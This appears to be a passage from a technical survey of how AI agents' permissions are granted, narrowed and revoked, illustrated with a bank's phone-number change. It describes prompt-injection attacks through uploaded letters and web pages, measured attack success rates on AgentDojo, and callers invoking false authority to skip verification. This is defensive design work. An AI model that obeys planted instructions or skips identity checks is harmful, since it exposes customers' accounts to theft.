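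Agenra therefore checks a change before it goes live. It tries to match every use of a permission under the old list with a use under the new one, at every step of every workflow. Some changes pass because of their form, such as raising a limit or adding a permission at the end of the list. For others, a program proposes a match and Lean, a tool for checking mathematical proofs, verifies it. The check usually takes about a tenth of a second.

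Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 changes to test this. Agenra approved all 21 that kept every workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one. The researchers don't claim the changes are typical of real maintenance, but they included one real case, in which Dyad, an open-source app builder, raised its agent's free message limit from five to ten. Agenra approved it, but the researchers' model differs from Dyad's software, which gives back the allowance when a message fails.

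Agenra's check tests whether the old workflows still work after a permission change, not whether the new permissions are safe. In the task where an agent may send Alice a report only once, raising the limit to two breaks no workflow, so the check approves the change. The agent can then send a second report if a reviewer approves it. Whenever a bank changes a permission, it needs one check that the workflows it wants to keep still work and another that the actions it wants to prevent are blocked.

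The approval also holds only if each task starts fresh under the new permissions. If the bank changes its rules at noon, it should usually let conversations already under way finish under the old ones. When the change closes a security hole, it is better to end those conversations and ask the customers to start again.

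## When permission should be withdrawn or narrowed

Most transitions in the bank's state machine give the customer more permission. If no event took permission away, the agent would end a long conversation able to do everything anybody had approved during it, even if the reasons for approval no longer held.

Each rule that grants a permission therefore needs a matching rule that withdraws it. Researchers have mostly neglected the rules for withdrawal. *Always-On Agents* found almost no work on making a credential expire when the permission behind it ends.

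### Eight reasons to close a gate

The bank's record already has fields for most of the events that should lead to a permission being withdrawn. It needs two more fields, one for a risk score and one to flag outside text in the agent's context window.

| Trigger | Field that changes | What closes |
|---|---|---|
| Time runs out | Level drops to none; grants go | Everything that needs a verified customer |
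| The task finishes | The task's grants go | Actions that only this task needed |
| The customer uses a grant | Uses left: 1 to 0 | A second change |
| The customer changes her request | Pending action and confirmed number go | The change, until she confirms the new details |
| Somebody else may be typing | Level drops to none | Everything to do with account 2071 |
| Attempts keep failing | Failed attempts rises | Risky actions, once the count reaches a limit |
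| The session looks suspicious | Risk score rises | Risky actions, until a stronger check or a human approves |
| Outside text enters the context | Outside text: no to yes | Sending data out, changing the account |

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes limiting each grant by both time and number of uses, in fields called `ttl_seconds` and `max_invocations`. The time limit is needed to end a grant that goes unused, such as when the customer confirms her new number and then goes to lunch. The use limit ends the grant once she has made the change, even if time remains.

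The end of a task can be harder to detect. The phone number task ends when the backend confirms the change, but many requests have no such moment. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) splits such requests into steps. When a user asks an agent to find duplicate records, show them to her and delete the one she approves, the runtime first issues a permission to read and summarise. It issues a separate permission to delete only after she approves one.

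Software can't directly detect that a different person has sat down at the keyboard, but the runtime may detect a new device or a long silence, and the model may pick up on a message such as "this is her husband, she's just popped out". The bank can safely let the model respond by writing to the record through a tool called `drop_verification`, which lowers the verification level to none. Unlike the dangerous `set_verified` tool, it could only make the customer prove her identity again if planted text got the model to call it. Rules that withdraw permissions can therefore rely on weaker evidence than rules that grant them.

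*Conversation-Aware Policies*, a guide to the ai-tool-guard library for checking tool calls, gives sample rules based on failures and risk scores. One blocks high-risk tools after three failed or refused calls in a conversation, and another is meant to lock them for 15 minutes after five. A third requires human approval for tools of medium risk or above once the session's risk score passes 0.7. The developer must decide how to calculate that score.

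These samples need work before use. They treat a missing count or score as zero, so they fail open when session data is missing. The code for the 15-minute lock also never resets the failure count. Unless the developer's session store clears it, the count is still at least five when the lock expires, so the next call fails and starts another lock.

A low risk score shouldn't be enough by itself to grant permission. *SMCP* (2026), a proposal for a more secure version of the Model Context Protocol, describes a policy that allows access to a sensitive function only if the risk is below "medium" and a verified human is in the chain of delegation.

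### When the agent reads outside text

Suppose the strongly verified customer uploads a letter from her phone company. The bank knows who she is but not who wrote the letter, which could contain planted instructions.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a rule against combining three things in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. Once a session has two of them, the runtime refuses the third. An agent that has looked up a customer's account and read an untrusted letter can't then get `change_phone`, and one that has already had the account data and `change_phone` can't read the letter.

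Giving the agent access to the letter caused the restriction, but taking that access away doesn't end it, because the letter's text is still in the context window. The restriction ends only when the runtime discards the whole context.

In the same proposal, each temporary permission uses up part of a budget, and it uses more as the session approaches a forbidden combination. The amount is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination already present. The multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two, and no budget is large enough to add the third.

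Restricting a whole session because of one document is safe but heavy-handed. *AgentKernel* (2026) calls this approach unusable for an agent's memory, because a single web excerpt would make most of the session's memory inaccessible. It labels individual items instead, and accepts the risk that an attacker may sometimes avoid the label by obscuring a text's source.

It is often better to keep untrusted text away from the main model altogether. In *L3M* (2026), a program gives the untrusted page to a second model that has no permissions, then reduces that model's answer to one of three fixed words. An instruction planted in the page can change only which word the main model receives, so the attacker has at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence per question. The bank's second model could answer "Does this letter show the new number?" with yes, no or unclear.

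Some tasks require the main model to read untrusted text directly. For those, *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) suggests an "untrusted mode", which shows the model the text but restricts what the agent can do. If the agent can't finish the task within those limits, it asks the user for approval.

### How much one approval covers

A closing rule matters more when the grant is broad. The same "yes" from a customer could cover four very different amounts.

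| Breadth of the grant | What the agent may do without asking again |
|---|---|
| One exact action | Change the number on account 2071 to the one ending 0142, once |
| One tool | Change the number again, to any number |
| A category of tools | Change the email and postal addresses too |
| The whole session | Use every tool it has |

Mastra's *Tool approvals and permissions*, a guide to a toolkit for building agents, describes three scopes of approval. The user can approve a single call, and the program can grant one tool for the rest of the session. The user can also answer `always_allow_category`, which approves every tool in the same category for the session. In the guide's sample setup, any tool with "write" or "delete" in its name belongs to the category "edit", so a user who approves one file write this way also approves every deletion until the session ends.

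This saves the user from many prompts, for example when editing fifty files. But the category depends on how a developer named the tools, and the user may never have seen those names. The guide shows how to list a session's grants but describes no way to withdraw one early.

### Leftover approvals in long-lived agents

Some agents keep approvals even after a session ends. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) examined the code of eight coding agents and found that four save approvals as rules for later use. Gemini CLI saves only the basic command. If a user lets it change the access settings of one file with `chmod`, it can later run `chmod` on other files without asking. Goose saves only the name of the tool.

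They then measured how quickly such rules build up over ordinary tasks. After one task, Goose would no longer ask permission for any of the test actions that would otherwise have required it. After 64 tasks, Gemini CLI would run 84% of such actions without asking, Codex 12% and OpenCode 11%.

Zhang and colleagues tested how this affects security using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while planted text instructs them to do something else. They ran 508 cases with six models. A layer of ordinary code allowed the actions that the current task needed, plus any tool approved during earlier harmless tasks, which numbered from 0 to 64. It blocked any other action that had a side effect. The researchers chose the earlier tasks in advance, without checking whether the approvals would help the attack.

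With no earlier tasks, no attack succeeded. With 64, attacks succeeded in 35.1% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 27.9% for GPT-4.1. The figures for GPT-4.1 show where the increase came from:

success = attempted × allowed without asking × worked

- no earlier tasks: 36.8% attempted, 0% allowed, so no successes
- 64 earlier tasks: 40.8% × 99.5% × 68.7% = 27.9%

The model was about as easy to mislead as before, but the old approvals had made the gate more permissive. Claude Sonnet 5 attempted the harmful action in only one case at each history length, and no attack on it succeeded. After 16 earlier tasks, however, the gate would have allowed that one attempt, which left the model itself as the only protection.

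The researchers kept the 64 earlier tasks and changed what each approval covered. "Same scope" means, for example, the same email domain. The Progent system writes a narrow policy for the current task, and PAuth ties each approval to the task the user gave it for.

| What an old approval covers | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same tool | 27.9% | 35.1% | 23.7% | 11.4% |
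| The same tool and scope | 8.8% | 11.6% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| The same tool and exact resource | 2.9% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| Progent's policy for the current task | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Nothing outside its own task (PAuth) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nothing; no reuse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The other two models stayed at or near zero throughout. Narrower approvals clearly help, but even an approval for one exact resource let some attacks through, because a later task can misuse the same account or file. The zeros in the last two rows are weak evidence of how well those methods work in general, because the injected action was never part of the current task and both methods were bound to block it.

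The study probably overstates how much a new request for approval would protect people, because it counts every such request as a refusal. Real users often approve these requests; Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

Saved approvals also raised attack success in tests of real agents, not just in a simulated gate. Across 55 command-line cases with Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, the average increase was 24.9 percentage points. In these cases, the approved command stayed the same, but a file or program it relied on had changed.

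The safest permission for the bank to grant covers one exact change, works once and expires when the session ends. Customers rarely change their phone number, so the bank loses almost nothing by asking each time.

### Permissions that only shrink, and permissions that can grow

Researchers disagree about whether a session's permissions may grow again after they have shrunk. Zhu and Wang take the stricter position. Their starting limit is the static policy, which sets out everything the agent may ever do. For each request, the runtime issues a short-lived certificate that lists the actions, records and effects the request needs. The certificate belongs to one user and session, has an expiry time, and can be revoked. It can remove permissions but never add them:

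P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a)

Here *u* is the user's request, *a* is the application through which the agent acts, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". A language model can help write the certificate, because no mistake it makes can give the session more permissions than the static policy allows.

Such a mistake can still leave far too much permission in place. In 306 trials with live models, the system completed no unsafe actions, but it accepted some unsafe requests as drafts for later review, at rates of 9% to 27%. A stricter step removed these drafts but made the agent much less useful.

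Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, let permissions grow again, but only on evidence and never past a ceiling that the user sets at the start. The runtime proposes a set of permitted effects and keeps those inside the ceiling *B*:

P_t = P_t^proposed ∩ B

The runtime may shrink this set at any time, but it may enlarge the set only with the kind of evidence specified in the original grant. Only a new grant from the user can replace *B*. Zhang and Zhang point out that an agent under an attacker's control can still pass tests and finish tasks, so a good record inside the session can't guarantee any limit tighter than *B*. A tighter guarantee requires evidence the session can't produce, such as a fresh approval from a person.

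One of ai-tool-guard's samples allows bulk updates without asking once a human has approved three different tools in a session. Three harmless approvals would be enough, even though they don't show whether a bulk update is safe.

The evidence behind an agent's permissions can also stop applying when the agent hasn't changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that earned its permissions in calm markets. In a severe disruption, the system might lower the agent's position limits or restrict it to making recommendations, then restore its permissions once the evidence supports them again. Shajari tested the design only with a simulated broker, and Zhang and Zhang offer a formal model without measurements.

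Identity verification can expand what a customer may do without breaking the rule that permissions only shrink, because Zhu and Wang compare each certificate with the static policy, not with the previous certificate. For example, the bank's static policy could let the agent change phone numbers for strongly verified customers. While a customer is anonymous, her certificate leaves out that action. When she passes the strong check, she gets a new certificate that includes it. Both certificates are within the policy.

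Verification fits the ceiling model even more easily. The bank's identity service supplies the evidence from outside the conversation, as Zhang and Zhang require. The ceiling would be everything a strongly verified customer may do in chat, and it could exclude closing the account.

A customer whose session expired should get her permissions back by passing a new identity check. But the check shouldn't restore actions that the runtime blocked because of a letter she uploaded, since the letter is still in the agent's context window. The bank should therefore let verification raise permissions up to a ceiling, but keep any restriction caused by outside text until a new session starts with an empty context.

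### Cancelling only what a change affects

When a customer changes her mind, the agent often doesn't need to cancel everything she has approved, although that is the simplest safe response. If she says "hang on, my daughter has that phone now", the agent has to stop using the confirmed number, but she has still passed the strong check.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, describe a way to cancel only the affected permissions. The runtime stores the task as a graph with three kinds of node: things the user has authorised, facts from trusted sources, and values derived from the other two. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. When a set of nodes Δ changes, the runtime updates these nodes and leaves the rest alone:

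affected = Δ ∪ {every node that depends on Δ, directly or indirectly}

Suppose a user is booking flights for two passengers, A and B, and has set a limit of $100 for B's fare.

1. She moves B's trip to Saturday. B's old date and chosen flight are no longer valid, but A's booking and B's price limit stay as they were.
2. The system looks up a Saturday flight for B, which costs $120.
3. It asks her one question, whether B's limit may rise to cover the extra $20.
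4. If she agrees, it checks the same booking again. Just before booking, it confirms that nothing it relied on has changed.

If the booking broke one of the airline's rules, the system would refuse it without asking the customer, because she can't waive those rules. Some consequences need her separate approval. For example, if she pays a $348 fare with a $500 non-refundable certificate, she has to approve both the payment and the loss of the remaining $152. Only trusted data sources and the authenticated user's responses can change the graph, so the model can't record an approval by itself.

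Wang and colleagues tested the method with three models on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The agents took at least one unsafe action in 75 of 492 runs without a guard, in 41 with AgentSpec, the best of the three other guards, and in 8 with the graph. The graph also led to the highest share of safely completed tasks in five of the six combinations of model and setting. The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash on retail tasks, which completed 85.1% safely with the graph and 86.8% with no guard.

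The most relevant comparison is with a version that cancelled all approvals after every change and asked again for any that were missing. It safely completed 60% to 70% of the airline tasks, depending on the model, while the full method safely completed 64% to 80%. There were only 50 tasks, so the difference is two to five tasks per model.

A second test used fixed rules instead of live models, changed several facts at once, and limited how many questions the user would answer.

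| After a change | Safe completions, up to 4 answers | Safe completions, up to 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using old approvals | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Cancel all approvals | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| Cancel only what is affected | 91.7% | 100% |

These cases involve repeated changes by design, so ordinary conversations would probably show a smaller gap. The method also depends on developers recording every dependency. If nobody recorded that B's flight depends on B's date, the old flight would stay approved after the trip moved to Saturday.

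### What tightening costs

Every rule that withdraws or narrows permission will affect some honest customers. Suppose a bank has 100,000 chats a day, ten of which involve fraud. If its risk score flags all ten but also 1% of the honest chats, it will flag about 1,000 honest customers a day. The bank can accept that if a flag means one more tap in the app, but not if it locks the account.

Asking too often can also make approval prompts less useful, because people who approve nearly all of them probably stop reading them. Parkinson and colleagues suggest treating repeated requests as a sign that the starting permissions are too narrow. If staff approve the same harmless lookup every day, the agent's owner can add it to the agent's standing permissions.

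If the customer's session expires while she is looking for her new number, she has to start again and may abandon the task. The runtime can warn her beforehand and let her renew the session with a tap in the app. If the session still expires, the runtime can keep the pending action, which grants nothing by itself, but hide it until someone passes the check again. The customer then has to repeat only the check and the confirmation.

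Withdrawing permission partway through a task can also do harm. Suppose the session expires after the bank has changed the customer's phone number but before it has sent a warning text to the old one. If expiry also blocks the text, the real owner may never find out about a theft. The runtime should therefore complete any protective step that an allowed action has already made necessary, even after it has withdrawn the customer's other permissions.

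## When the facts change between the decision and the action

At 14:06 the bank's gate checks the record. Every condition holds, so it allows the phone number change. The backend writes the new number a moment later. If a fraud officer blocks the account in between, the change still goes ahead on a decision that is no longer right. This is stale authorization, which means acting on an "allow" after the facts behind it have changed.

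Programmers call the wider problem "time of check to time of use". Lilienthal and Hong studied it in language-model agents in *Mind the Gap* (2025), using a benchmark of 66 tasks. Their three defences together reduced the rate of such flaws only from 12% to 8%.

### Eleven credits out of ten

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) gives a small example. A team can spend up to 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents, A and B, each ask to transfer 1 credit. The rule denies any transfer that would bring the total spent in the last 24 hours above the limit.

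| Step | What happens | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate checks A's request, finds that 9 + 1 is within the limit, and allows it | 9 |
| 2 | The gate checks B's request against the same 9 credits and allows it | 9 |
| 3 | A's transfer goes through | 10 |
| 4 | B's transfer goes through | 11 |

Both checks were correct when the gate made them. The database may also fail to detect the conflict, because A takes money from Alice's account, B takes money from Bob's, and the transfers conflict only in their combined effect on the team's total.

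Human approval can stretch the gap from milliseconds to hours. Suppose A's transfer needs a manager's approval.

| Step | What happens | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate sends A's request to the manager | 9 |
| 2 | While she decides, B's transfer passes its check and goes through | 10 |
| 3 | She approves A's transfer | 10 |
| 4 | The runtime carries out A's transfer because she approved it | 11 |

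By step 4, the runtime is relying on a stale approval. The manager may have checked the budget carefully when the request arrived, but nobody told her that the budget had since changed. If the runtime checks the budget again at step 4, it refuses the transfer, which protects the limit but wastes her time.

### Policy-state serializability

Peng calls the missing guarantee policy-state serializability. It requires that all the finished requests can be put in some order, as if the system had handled them one at a time, so that every decision is correct at its point in that order. The system may still work on many requests at once, as long as the outcome matches such an order.

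The precise version starts from the policy state *S*, which holds the facts that the rules may read. For each request *i* in the line:

```
decision_i = P_i(request_i, Q_i(S_i, request_i))

S_(i+1) = E_i(S_i, request_i)   if decision_i = allow
S_(i+1) = S_i                   if decision_i = deny
```

*Q* reads the relevant facts from the state just before the request, *P* applies the rules to those facts, and *E* is the action's effect on the state. If one request finished before another began, the ordering of requests must keep them in that order. It must also produce the same effects and final state as the real run.

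No such line explains the 11 credits. With 10 credits already spent, the rule would deny whichever transfer came second, but the real run allowed both.

The definition covers only finished requests, so a system can satisfy it and still refuse a transfer that a manager has approved. It also doesn't cover whether the rules themselves are sound, so a system with a badly written budget rule can satisfy it.

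### Four remedies

| Remedy | How it closes the gap | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One global lock | The system handles one request at a time, from check to effect | Unrelated requests wait, and a slow approval can hold up everybody |
| Database transaction | The database treats the check and the write as one unit | The rule usually ends up inside backend code, where the people responsible for policy can't easily read or change it |
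| Reservation | The system sets the credit aside while the manager decides | Other requests fail for lack of a credit that nobody may end up using |
| Second check just before the effect | The system reads the facts again and acts only if they still hold | An approved request can fail at the last moment |

A second check is useful only if the facts can't change between the check and the action. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the PostgreSQL database, with another program changing the data at the worst possible moment. Code that checked the facts and then wrote in a separate step made unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as code with no check. The condition has to be part of the write, as in "set the new number if the account isn't blocked".

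MasuGate, Peng's prototype, is designed to provide the safety of a transaction while keeping the rules separate from the backend code. Policy authors write short rules in a restricted language. Backend developers declare which facts each rule reads and each action changes, using labels such as `team-budget:research`. The runtime then locks only the labels a request uses, so two requests from the same team run one at a time while other teams' requests proceed. The guarantee fails if a developer leaves out a label or an administrator's script changes the budget directly.

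### What the MasuGate tests found

Peng first sent 256 transfers against a budget with room for 50. A simple program that checked and then acted let through about 79 on average. Cedar, the policy language from AWS, let through about 81 when the program passed it the spending total with each request. Cedar can evaluate only the total it receives, so this isn't a fault in its logic. MasuGate, a global lock and a hand-written transaction all allowed exactly 50.

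The next test measured speed on 512 transfers spread over 16 separate budgets. With no extra work in each request, MasuGate handled 88.9 transfers a second, about the same as the hand-written transaction and 13% fewer than the global lock. When each request included 10 milliseconds of work, MasuGate handled 86.4 a second, 7% slower than the hand-written transaction, and the global lock fell to 52.7.

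In exchange, the rules stay readable. Peng made five changes to the policy, such as replacing a daily limit with a weekly one. Both the hand-written version and MasuGate needed 22 changed lines. In the hand-written version, all of them were in trusted backend code, while MasuGate needed only 4 there and 18 in the policy.

The remedies differed more when a human had to approve the action. In one test, a transfer waited for approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one competing for the same budget arrived.

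- A global lock held throughout the wait protected the approved transfer, but none of the unrelated ones finished before the decision.
- A second check let all 16 finish, but the competitor took the budget and the approved transfer failed.
- A reservation let all 16 finish, refused the competitor at once and kept the budget for the approved transfer.

Reservations look like the best choice for budgets and stock, although the prototype performed poorly under load. With 64 teams and a tenth of all transfers waiting one second for approval, reservations protected every approval, but only 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished in that time. With the second check, 18.0% finished in time, but every approval was lost.

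The last test simulated agents buying goods from shared stock with shared budgets. It used a script instead of a language model, with a 50-millisecond pause to represent the model's reasoning time. Peng compared MasuGate with two products for controlling agents, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent. The table gives averages over five runs of 256 attempted purchases.

| System | Purchases completed | Purchases that were valid |
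|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 |
| MasuGate, second check | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| MasuGate, reservations | 70.6 | 70.6 |

Microsoft's toolkit never broke the daily cost limit, because its own counter checks and charges in one step. It broke the limits on team budgets and stock, where the check came first and the database write later. Peng concentrated demand on busy teams and items and started the busy team near its limit, so these figures show that the failure is possible but not how often it would happen at a real company. They also don't measure how a model would react to a refusal.

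### One customer with two open chats

The bank faces the same race when a customer has passed the strong check in two open chats, one on her laptop and one on her phone. The bank allows one change a day and stores the count with the account, but if both gates read the count before either chat makes a change, each gate reads zero and allows a change.

A version number on the account prevents this. Suppose both gates read the account at version 31. The backend then runs this as a single step:

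```
set number = new number, changes_today = 1, version = 32
on account 2071
only if version = 31
```

The laptop's request succeeds. The phone's request writes nothing because the account is now at version 32, so the runtime has to read the account again. The record now shows that the customer has used her one change.

Version numbers cause false alarms because they go up even when somebody corrects the spelling of the customer's street. In PostgreSQL tests by Zheng, Long and colleagues, a version check blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after a simultaneous change. Checking the actual conditions, such as `changes_today = 0`, blocked none of them. Neither method allowed an unsafe write in the situations the conditions covered, but the condition check missed all five hazards that its conditions left out. The 80% mostly reflects how many of the harmless changes touched the same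 record. For the bank, a false alarm only requires another read, so the version check seems a good default.

The runtime has to store the version number that the model was given. When the researchers instead used the number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote the wrong number in 43.7% of its requests, and that number sometimes matched the new version. Larger models probably copy numbers more reliably, but there is no reason to rely on them for this.

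A version check on the account also can't detect a change outside the account. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that is about to deploy software when somebody revokes the only approval. The software hasn't changed, so its version still matches and the deployment goes ahead.

If one service holds the approvals and another holds the accounts, a single write can't check both. Santos-Grueiro's solution resembles the bank's signed approval. The approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permit for the exact action, and the account service uses up the permit in the same step as the write. In tests, the whole process typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds. However, a revocation made after the permit is issued has no effect until the permit expires. Permits with very short lifetimes reduce that risk but can expire before a legitimate request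 is completed.

### A call that times out

Suppose the runtime sends the backend a request to mail a replacement debit card and receives no response. The card may or may not be on its way. As with Alice's report, a reservation made before the request prevents a duplicate but may leave the customer without a card.

An idempotency key lets the runtime retry an action safely. The key is a unique label for one intended action, and the runtime sends it with every attempt. The receiving service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result instead of posting another card.

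Agents repeat requests for risky actions often enough to need a safeguard. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, ran 10,152 trials in which the outcome of a risky action was uncertain. The agent requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of all trials and in 58.0% of those where the confirmation was lost.

Single-use tokens alone don't prevent duplicate transfers. In the researchers' example, a user confirms a $500 transfer, the issuer creates a token, and the transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost, so the agent requests another token. If the issuer has recorded only that the first token was used, it will create a second one, and another $500 will leave the account.

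Their system, CapLease, stores the user's confirmation together with the exact action and the number of permitted uses. A repeated request leads back to the same entry and earns no new permission. Each use moves from "issued" to "prepared" before the runtime calls the service, and to "committed" when a receipt arrives. The key comes from that entry:

`key = hash(entry, number of this use, tool)`

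After a crash, the runtime finds the use marked "prepared" and repeats the call with the same key. In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the process, no action took effect twice as long as the receiving service honoured the key. Duplicates returned with a service that ignored keys. An ordinary table on a server prevented repeats just as well as CapLease's signed tokens, so the bank can use a table instead.

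*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent, the action, its details and a time slot. Recomputing the key in the next time slot would produce a new one, and two genuine payments of the same amount to the same person in one slot could count as one. Tying the key to the customer's confirmation avoids both problems. For services that don't accept keys, the same paper has a verifier confirm that the action hasn't already succeeded before the agent retries, which still leaves a small window for duplicates.

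The model shouldn't choose the key either. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) offered models a valid key alongside an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the extra one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no mistakes.

### A session restored from an old checkpoint

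Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so that an agent can recover from a crash or a user can go back and try something else. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's memory but can't undo what the agent has done to the outside world.

*Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives an example from LangGraph, a popular framework. The checkpoint records that the user has approved a payment the agent hasn't made yet. The agent pays, then recovers from the checkpoint and pays again under the same approval.

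An idempotency key won't prevent a duplicate payment if the model generates a new key after a restore. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports duplicate payments in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without. A restore can also bring back used approvals, because the old checkpoint still contains them. A service that checked only an approval's signature accepted a used approval in both attempts, while a service that kept a list of used approvals refused it. These tests were tiny and used one model, but the mechanism is simple enough that larger tests would probably agree. None of the 12 frameworks surveyed in the paper guarantees that a tool call takes effect only once. Research on the subject is also thin, since only 27 of the 435 works in *Always-On Agents* include any way to roll an agent back.

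The bank can restore a conversation from a checkpoint, but it should never roll back the record of what has happened. Counters, used grants and idempotency keys belong in storage that no checkpoint can overwrite. After a restore, the runtime reads that storage and gives the model a list of the steps already completed.

*ACRFence* proposes keeping a log of irreversible actions and using a small model to compare each new call with the log. If the new call means the same as a logged one, the agent gets the old result. If it differs, for example by naming another recipient, the system blocks it until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of work. The researchers hadn't built this yet, and they acknowledge that the model could make mistakes. For a tool with a few fixed fields, ordinary code can compare the account and the amount more reliably.

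### What exactly the approver agreed to

An approval can also become stale because the action changes. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for now-fixed faults in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw could run an approved script after someone had rewritten it. In the other twelve, the approval never covered what the agent did. Cursor, for instance, showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they can't be used to estimate how common such faults are across products.

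Some frameworks leave the recheck to the developer. LangChain's approval feature shows the reviewer the state at the time of the request, then runs the call after approval without rechecking it. In tests with five models, it carried out all 28 writes whose justification had changed in the meantime, while adding a check blocked all 28.

European payment rules offer a model for approvals. When somebody pays online, the authentication code must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and a change to either voids the code. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, extend this to every detail of an agent's action:

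`hash(action that runs) = hash(action approved)`

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different hash. If the model alters one digit of the phone number after the customer approves it, the hash no longer matches and the approval is void. Like the bank's signed approval, each of these approvals expires and works only once.

The approval should also cover the facts the approver relied on. In the UT Austin lecture, a request to publish a quiz states that no student has attempted it and that it isn't yet public. The program checks both again just before publishing. If either has changed, the program stops and prepares a new request for the human.

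The facts that permit an action must all belong to the same approval. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a support ticket with two approvals. Approval 3 was given when the ticket was at version 7 and is still in force. The ticket then moved to version 8, and approval 4 was given for that version but later withdrawn. A gate that checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval names the current version would find approval 3 for the first check and approval 4 for the second. It would then allow a change that no approval in force covers.

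If an approval depends on too many facts, irrelevant changes can void it. For example, if the bank tied the customer's approval of a new phone number to her whole record, a change to her marketing preferences would void the approval. The bank should tie it only to the details of the action and the facts that could reasonably change her answer.

Even an exact approval covers only one action, so it can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Muruaga's agent, for example, could both read confidential documents and send email. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes tracking where data came from and showing the approver the consequence of the pending action. With Muruaga's agent, the approver would see a warning that the email contains text from a confidential document.

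## What tests of staged agents have measured

An agent that refuses every request stops honest customers as well as strangers from changing a phone number, so tests of agents whose permissions depend on stages need at least three measures.

- **Forbidden actions prevented:** of the attempts to get something the rules forbid, the share that failed.
- **Legitimate tasks completed:** of the requests the rules allow, the share that the agent carried out correctly.
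- **Users wrongly refused or left stuck:** of the users with an allowed request, the share that the agent turned away or left with no next step.

An agent that refuses everything turns away 100% of the requests it should refuse, but it also serves 0% of honest customers and turns away 100% of them. The shares of honest customers served and turned away needn't add up to 100%, because an agent can also do the wrong thing. Out of 100 honest customers, a bank's agent might serve 80 correctly, turn away 12 and change the wrong detail for 8. The 12 refusals suggest that the rules or the identity check are too strict, while the 8 errors suggest that the model makes mistakes. Published tests rarely report all three measures, and some combine them in a single score.

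### Rules held in the prompt

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents follow standard operating procedures, the step-by-step rules that companies write for their staff. The newest version has 167 tools in seven areas of customer service. The first version, released in March 2025 as *AgentOrca*, had 663 tasks in five areas, including banking and healthcare.

In that first version, every rule exists twice. The agent gets it as text in its prompt, and a parallel copy of the system runs it as code. For example, a user who wants to book a driving test must be at least 16 and must have passed a knowledge test. The code version works out whether the booking is allowed and what the database should contain afterwards. An agent passes a task only if it meets three conditions:

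1. It took no action whose conditions the code found to be false.
2. The final database matches the one the code version produced.
3. It made the required lookups before acting.

Under the third condition, an agent that books the test without looking up the user's age fails, even if the user turns out to be 30 and eligible.

GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49%, and five other models between 31% and 44%. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, passed 92% of the healthcare tasks, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. Current models would probably do much better.

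Pass rates fell further when the rules became more complex or when users tried to persuade the agent to ignore them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 39% of the healthcare tasks in the main test, but as few as 25% under these harder conditions. Persuasion wouldn't work on the bank's `allow` function, which reads only the state record and the request.

The pass rate combines all three measures, because an agent fails a task if it either books a test for a 14-year-old or refuses one to a 30-year-old. Li and colleagues used the code only to mark the agents' work, not to block their actions. A gate built from the same code would have stopped every forbidden booking, but the scores don't show how many allowed bookings the agents would then have completed.

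### What callers got out of a bank's voice agents

*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 voice agents on the card line of a fictional bank. An AI caller worked through 100 scenarios three times with each agent, making 3,300 calls in total.

The verification rule, which was in the prompt, required the caller to give the last four digits of a card, a name, and either the address or the phone number on file. The agent could look up the account to check the answers, but it wasn't allowed to reveal anything until they matched. The lookup therefore put the customer's private data in the model's context window before the agent had verified the caller.

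Each row of the table covers one scenario, with three calls to each of the 11 agents.

| What happened on the call | Handled correctly, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Caller used a branch manager's authority to try to skip verification | 33 |
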